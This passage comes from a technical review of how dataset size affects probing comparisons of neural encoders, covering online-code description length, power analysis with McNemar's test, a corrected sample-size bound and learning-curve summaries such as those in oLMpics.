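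The formula doesn't support that conclusion. Only the code length of the probe itself is the same for both encoders. The first term is n times the probe's average training loss, which depends on the representation, so any difference in that loss makes the code lengths diverge as n grows. In the ELMo results, the final losses on layers 0 and 1 differ by about 0.09 nats, which comes to about 43,000 nats over 474,838 words. The code lengths differ by 39,800, so the difference in loss can explain almost all of the gap.

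A weaker version of the objection deserves more attention. If the probe added the same amount to the code length for every encoder, description length on a large dataset would rank encoders the same way as the loss, and there would be little reason to compute it. But on ELMo the amount does seem to vary. Allowing for rounding, the final losses on layers 1 and 2 could differ by at most 0.02 nats, or 9,500 nats over the dataset, while the code lengths differ by 12,800 nats. At least a quarter of the difference in code length must come from how quickly the probe learned. This probe had two hidden layers, however, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra were mainly concerned with linear probes.

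Even linear probes could differ in cost between two encoders with vectors of the same length. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the cost of learning for a broad class of simple models, which replaces p with a quantity that depends on the true distribution of the data. This quantity equals p when the model is correct, but a linear probe is rarely exactly correct. The Penn Treebank may also be too small for the approximation, which puts the cost of a linear probe alone at several times the length of the entire code that Voita and Titov measured with a larger probe.

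The objection that there are one model class and two datasets depends partly on how the comparison is described. The labels are the same for both encoders, and only the vectors differ. If we treat each encoder and its probe together as a model of the original sentences, there are two model classes and one dataset, as the principle requires. Li and colleagues frame the comparison of encoders as a model selection problem in this way.

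The paper's empirical result doesn't depend on the formula. Once Ray Choudhury and Kalra had removed the test items that a probe could memorise, ordinary accuracy separated trained from random encoders on most datasets. That is a good reason to think that description length isn't always necessary to separate them, though they say they don't intend a general criticism of it.

Ray Choudhury has since used the online code himself, in a study of highlight explanations with Sun and colleagues. The study compares different inputs to the same kind of probe, which is the use the 2023 objection questioned, but it doesn't discuss the objection. Sun and colleagues first trained the probe on 10% of the data, then updated it after every ten examples, and reported bits per example, averaged over ten random orders. Because they used up to 2,000 examples from some datasets and 1,000 from others, these figures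 aren't strictly comparable between datasets, but the explanation methods can still be compared within each one.

### Newer measures without a chosen target

Three papers from 2026 avoid setting ε by using the loss of the final model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines

EDL = description length − n × (test loss of the final model).

Unlike the surplus, this measure needs no target and no estimate of the lowest possible loss, so a researcher can compute it from any finite dataset. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses a similar area, between the loss curve and the final loss, to estimate how much structure a model has learned from a dataset.

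This brings back the original problem for comparing representations, because the final loss depends on n. In the worked example, going from 400 to 800 labels raises A's excess from 150 to 174 bits and B's from 300 to 540. B's excess grows more because its probe is still improving.

A smaller excess also does not mean a better representation. A's excess is smaller partly because its probe has learned less. If the labels are random and independent of the inputs, the probe has nothing general to learn and the expected excess is zero.

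*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* also states that the excess converges to the surplus above the lowest achievable loss as the data grow. This holds for the average per example but not necessarily for the total. If the loss after n examples is a + b/√n, the total surplus above the lowest achievable loss, a, is about 2b√n and the excess is about b√n, so the difference between them grows with n.

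The measure was designed for a different question, whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. According to the paper, the excess per example falls steadily as data are added if the model already has the ability, and may rise before it falls if the ability is new. Researchers studying this question are therefore looking for the dependence on n as evidence.

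*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* subtracts the final model's loss on its own training labels, instead of its test loss, from the online code. The paper proves that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, this difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The result gives some support to Voita and Titov's reading of the extra bits as the size of the model, and it doesn't require counting parameters. But these networks have almost no training loss to subtract, so the difference is nearly the whole online code and depends on n in the same way.

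## How should a probing comparison be run and reported so that dataset size does not decide it?

Dataset size can affect a probing comparison in two ways. The test set may be too small to show which encoder is ahead at the chosen number of probe training examples, n, or the true ranking of the encoders may change with n. A larger test set makes the comparison at one n more precise, but it can't show which encoder would be ahead at a different n.

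In the invented example with floors of 0.30 and 0.20, φ₁ is ahead with 400 training examples and φ₂ is ahead with 6,400. If two researchers each used one of these training sizes and a very large test set, they could both be certain of their rankings and still disagree. At 1,600 examples the losses are equal, so no test set could establish that one encoder is better.

### Is there enough data to tell two scores apart?

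Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to choose the dataset size for a probing experiment. The researcher runs a small pilot study, measures the gap between the two configurations being compared, and uses a bound from learning theory to calculate how many training examples the full study needs. Zhu and colleagues then checked the recommended sizes with a power analysis, which estimates the probability that a statistical test will detect a real difference. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%.

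They used McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same items and uses only the items that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose only probe A is right on 150 of 4,000 test words, and only probe B is right on 100. The test statistic is (150 − 100)²/(150 + 100) = 10, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. With 1,000 words and the same proportions, the counts would be about 38 and 25, and the statistic only 2.7. If these proportions are true, the test's power is about 88% with 4,000 words and 35% with 1,000.

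The table shows roughly how many test items different comparisons needed. The small neural probe has one hidden layer of 20 units.

| Comparison | Task | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Swapped words | 256 |
| GloVe and GloVe with added noise (variance 0.1) | Verb tense | 1,024 |
| GloVe and GloVe with less noise (variance 0.03) | Verb tense | 16,384 |
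| BERT and GloVe | Verb tense | 4,096 |
| Logistic regression and the small neural probe, on BERT | Sentence length | 3,072 |
| Logistic regression and the small neural probe, on BERT | Swapped words | More than 16,384 |

Many of these comparisons need less data than SentEval supplies, so Zhu and colleagues argue for calculating the required size instead of collecting as much data as the budget allows. The method can't compare scores on two different tasks, because McNemar's test needs both classifiers to label the same items.

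In the last comparison, the absolute difference between the two probes averaged 1.3 points. A consistent gap of that size should normally be detectable with 16,384 items, so which probe was ahead probably changed between training runs. McNemar's test compares two particular trained probes and does not account for this variation. Measuring it requires training the probes several times.

### An error in the bound

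The bound limits how much worse a trained probe can be than the best probe in its family. If the family contains |F| possible probes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extra error is at most

m(n) = √( 2(ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

The size of the family matters because a bad probe can fit the training data by luck, and a larger family gives more chances for this to happen. If the gap Δ between two trained probes is larger than both their margins combined, the best probes in the two families must be in the same order. Setting Δ = 2m(n) gives the recommended training size:

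n = 8(ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / Δ².

A valid bound of this kind would show which encoder is ahead at n and that the floors of the two learning curves are in the same order, so the ranking would hold with unlimited data.

However, the preprint by Zhu and colleagues counts the possible probes incorrectly. A linear probe for a yes-or-no task on BERT has D + 1 = 769 parameters of 32 bits each. Each parameter can take any of 2³² values independently of the others, so there are 2^(32(D + 1)) possible probes, not 2³² × (D + 1) as the preprint states.

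The correction raises ln|F| from 28.8 to about 17,057. The sizes recommended in the preprint fit the formula with the smaller count and δ = 10⁻⁸. With the correct count and the same δ, they grow by a factor of about 356. For example, the recommendation for distinguishing BERT from its damaged copy, based on the pilot with 64 test items, rises from 22,263 training examples to 7.9 million. At 16,384 examples, the margin m rises from 0.08 to 1.44. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that size.

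This doesn't mean that probes need millions of examples, because counting every combination of bits is a crude way to measure how flexible a linear probe is, and learning theory has sharper bounds. The power results don't depend on this count. They come from probes that Zhu and colleagues trained at each size.

Even with the smaller count, the recommended sizes were much too large. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million training examples depending on the pilot, although 16,384 gave enough power. The largest came from a pilot where the gap was only 0.9 points, and Zhu and colleagues attribute such variation to probes that trained badly. The formula divides by the square of the measured gap, so halving the gap quadruples the recommended size. Researchers can still use the pilot and the power analysis without the bound.

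### Measuring the whole curve

To find out whether the ranking of two encoders changes with n, a researcher must train probes at several training set sizes. Every encoder should be tested at every size on the same fixed test set, which should not overlap with any of the training data. If the test set grows with n, as it did in the power analysis, the precision of the scores changes with n too. Using the same test items also allows paired tests. In a tagging task, the researcher should assign whole sentences to the training or test set, because words from the same sentence are not independent.

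The training sizes should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example by doubling each time, because a probe's loss usually changes much more between 100 and 200 examples than between 30,000 and 30,100. Halving the 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank nine times gives ten sizes, the smallest with 78 sentences. The nine smaller sets together contain about as many sentences as the full set, so training on all ten takes roughly twice the computation of one full run.

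Each training set should contain the next smaller one. Any difference between the results at 400 and 800 examples then comes from the 400 added examples rather than from a new sample. Both encoders should receive the same sets, so that neither benefits from a lucky draw. Because the sets are nested, an unusual sample at the small end affects every later point. The researcher should therefore repeat the sequence with several independent draws and treat each sequence as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

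How to draw the training examples depends on the purpose of the comparison. Eger and colleagues kept each class's share the same at every size, which prevents a small sample from missing a common class by chance. They also tested class imbalance, which seemed to matter less than training size or the type of probe. But someone who labels the first 50 conversations that arrive will not get fixed shares. To predict how well a detector built that way would work, a researcher should draw examples at random and accept the extra variation.

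Small training sets need the most repeated draws. Suppose five draws give an average gap of 1.0 point between two encoders, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0 to 2 points, which barely establishes which encoder scores higher. With large training sets, the spread between runs can understate the uncertainty because the draws overlap. Two random halves of a dataset share about half their examples. At full size every draw is identical, so the spread reflects only the random seeds and not how much the result would change with a newly collected dataset.

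The untrained encoder's random weights are another source of variation. A single untrained network might be unusually good or bad, so it is better to use several.

Regularisation needs to be tuned separately at each training set size, and tuning uses labels too. SentEval supplies 10,000 validation sentences per task, so a probe that trains on 2,000 sentences and is tuned on all 10,000 has used 12,000 labels. That does little harm when the aim is to compare encoders under good conditions. But if the claim is that 2,000 labels are enough, it is misleading, and the validation examples should come out of the same 2,000.

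The graph of learning curves should include the untrained encoders and the word-type majority baseline alongside the trained encoders. Both baselines improve with more training data, so a baseline measured only with the full dataset is too strong a comparison for a probe trained on 1% of it.

If two curves cross, the researcher should report a range for the crossing point. In the invented example, the loss on φ₂ minus the loss on φ₁ is 4/√n − 0.10, which is zero at 1,600 examples. If the measured difference has a margin of error of ±0.02, it is uncertain which loss is lower when 4/√n is between 0.08 and 0.12, or from about 1,100 to 2,500 examples. Halving the margin of error narrows this range to between about 1,300 and 2,000 examples but does not remove the crossing. If the curves do not cross at the sizes tested, the report should give the range of those sizes, because the curves might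 cross outside it.

The same precautions apply to the online code, whose length depends on the order of the examples. Zhu and colleagues found that its early blocks sometimes took more bits than they would under the uniform code, especially when the first examples were unbalanced. Averaging over several orders reduces this problem. Computing the code also produces a loss for every block, so a researcher can publish the learning curve with the total without extra computation.

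### Learning curves in oLMpics

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2020) made learning curves central to a probing study. They tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa on eight reasoning tasks, such as choosing "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence about two people's ages. For the six tasks in which the model fills in one missing word, they froze the encoder and trained only the output head, a small network that the model already used to predict missing words.

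In most cases they used seven training sizes: 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. They averaged accuracy over several random seeds and also measured it with no training (zero-shot), which is possible because the output head is pretrained. A low zero-shot score may only mean that the wording of the task is unfamiliar to the model, which a few training examples might fix.

The age task shows why the curves are useful. RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT-large trained by masking whole words both reached 100% after training, but with no training RoBERTa-large already scored 98% and the BERT model scored 70%. The training sentences used ages from 43 to 120 and the test sentences ages from 15 to 38, so the probe could not succeed by memorising individual numbers.

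Talmor and colleagues also measured learning curves for a control that reduced each sentence to the two ages and the blank between them, and replaced the answers with nonsense words. RoBERTa-large fell to chance on this control. The BERT model's accuracy fell much less, which suggests that it learned part of the task from the probe's training data.

Because so many curves are hard to read, they summarised each by its highest accuracy at any training set size and by a weighted average, WS. To emphasise what the model had encoded before the probe's training, they chose weights of 0.23, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07, from the smallest training set to the largest.

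Talmor and colleagues describe WS as related to the online code, but WS gives most of its weight to small training sets, while the online code gives most to large ones. The three smallest sizes carry 60% of the weight in WS. In an online code with blocks ending at the same seven sizes, the probe trained on 62 examples would encode fewer than 2% of the labels, and the probe trained on 2,000 would encode half of them.

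The table gives both summaries for some of the models that Talmor and colleagues tested. The baseline uses GloVe word vectors and a head with random starting weights. Chance is 50% for object sizes and 33% for the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | WS | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is larger | BERT-large | 56 | 66 |
| | BERT-base | 55 | 72 |
| | Baseline | 57 | 74 |
| Which category two things share | BERT-large | 54 | 57 |
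| | RoBERTa-base | 50 | 59 |
| | BERT-base | 48 | 50 |
| | Baseline | 33 | 47 |
| Which of three ages is the oldest | BERT-large, whole-word | 41 | 65 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 36 | 49 |

A model can lead another on WS but trail it on highest accuracy, and WS alone does not show this. On shared categories, BERT-large is 4 points ahead of RoBERTa-base on WS but 2 points behind on highest accuracy. On object sizes, it is 1 point ahead of BERT-base on WS but 6 points behind on highest accuracy. The tables give no spread between seeds, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

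WS can also hide learning. On shared categories, the baseline's WS equals chance, although its accuracy reached 47% at some dataset size. The baseline trails BERT-base by 15 points on WS but by only 3 on highest accuracy. Its slow start is probably due in part to its untrained head, since the language models began with a head that could already predict words. The gap therefore reflects both the representation and the head.

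On the task with three ages, the whole-word BERT model reached 65% only as the training set approached 4,000 examples. That size has a weight of 0.07, so the model's WS of 41 mostly reflects scores much closer to chance. A model that scored 41% at every size would have the same WS.

Any fixed set of weights has this problem, because it determines in advance how much each part of the curve matters. WS also depends on the list of sizes, so values from studies that use different lists aren't comparable. The highest accuracy is the largest of seven noisy scores, so it tends to be slightly too high, and it doesn't show how many examples the model needed. Publishing the accuracy at each size would avoid these problems, and a summary could then help readers interpret the curves.

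### Matching the measure to the purpose

The best measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a quick comparison, logistic regression with about 10,000 examples is convenient, and Eger and colleagues found this setting the most stable.

| Purpose | What to measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a detector from few labels | Performance at the number of labels available, or the ε sample complexity if the application sets a target | Variation between random draws, and the validation labels used |
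| Ranking layers or encoders | Loss and accuracy over the whole range of n | The type of probe, the range of sizes, and any crossing with its uncertainty |
| Showing what pretraining taught the encoder | The gap between trained and untrained encoders at every n | Several untrained encoders, the majority baseline, and results on items the probe could not have memorised |

For a detector, the relevant performance measure is the one the application needs, such as the share of dangerous conversations caught at an acceptable rate of false alarms. A layer that gives lower loss but catches fewer of those conversations is no use to the developer. A single number is harder to justify when ranking layers, because there is no such target. If space allows only one number, whether accuracy or description length, it should be reported with the n used to obtain it.

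Claims about pretraining need the most controls. Testing the probe on new words, or on numbers outside the training range as in the age task, helps show whether it has memorised individual items.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that compare probes or methods for practical use often report results at several training set sizes. Examples include *Beyond Token Scale*, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* and the work of Kantamneni and colleagues.

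Papers about what a network has learned more often use one probe training set size. *Learning to Read Out*, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* each compare the trained network with an untrained control at a single size. The many random copies of BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* give a good estimate of how much untrained encoders vary, but only at one size per experiment. Jeon and colleagues, however, varied the share of labels.

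These few papers are not a representative sample, but using a single training size is especially risky when comparing an encoder with an untrained one. Such comparisons accounted for most of the reversals between encoders in Zhang and Bowman's results.
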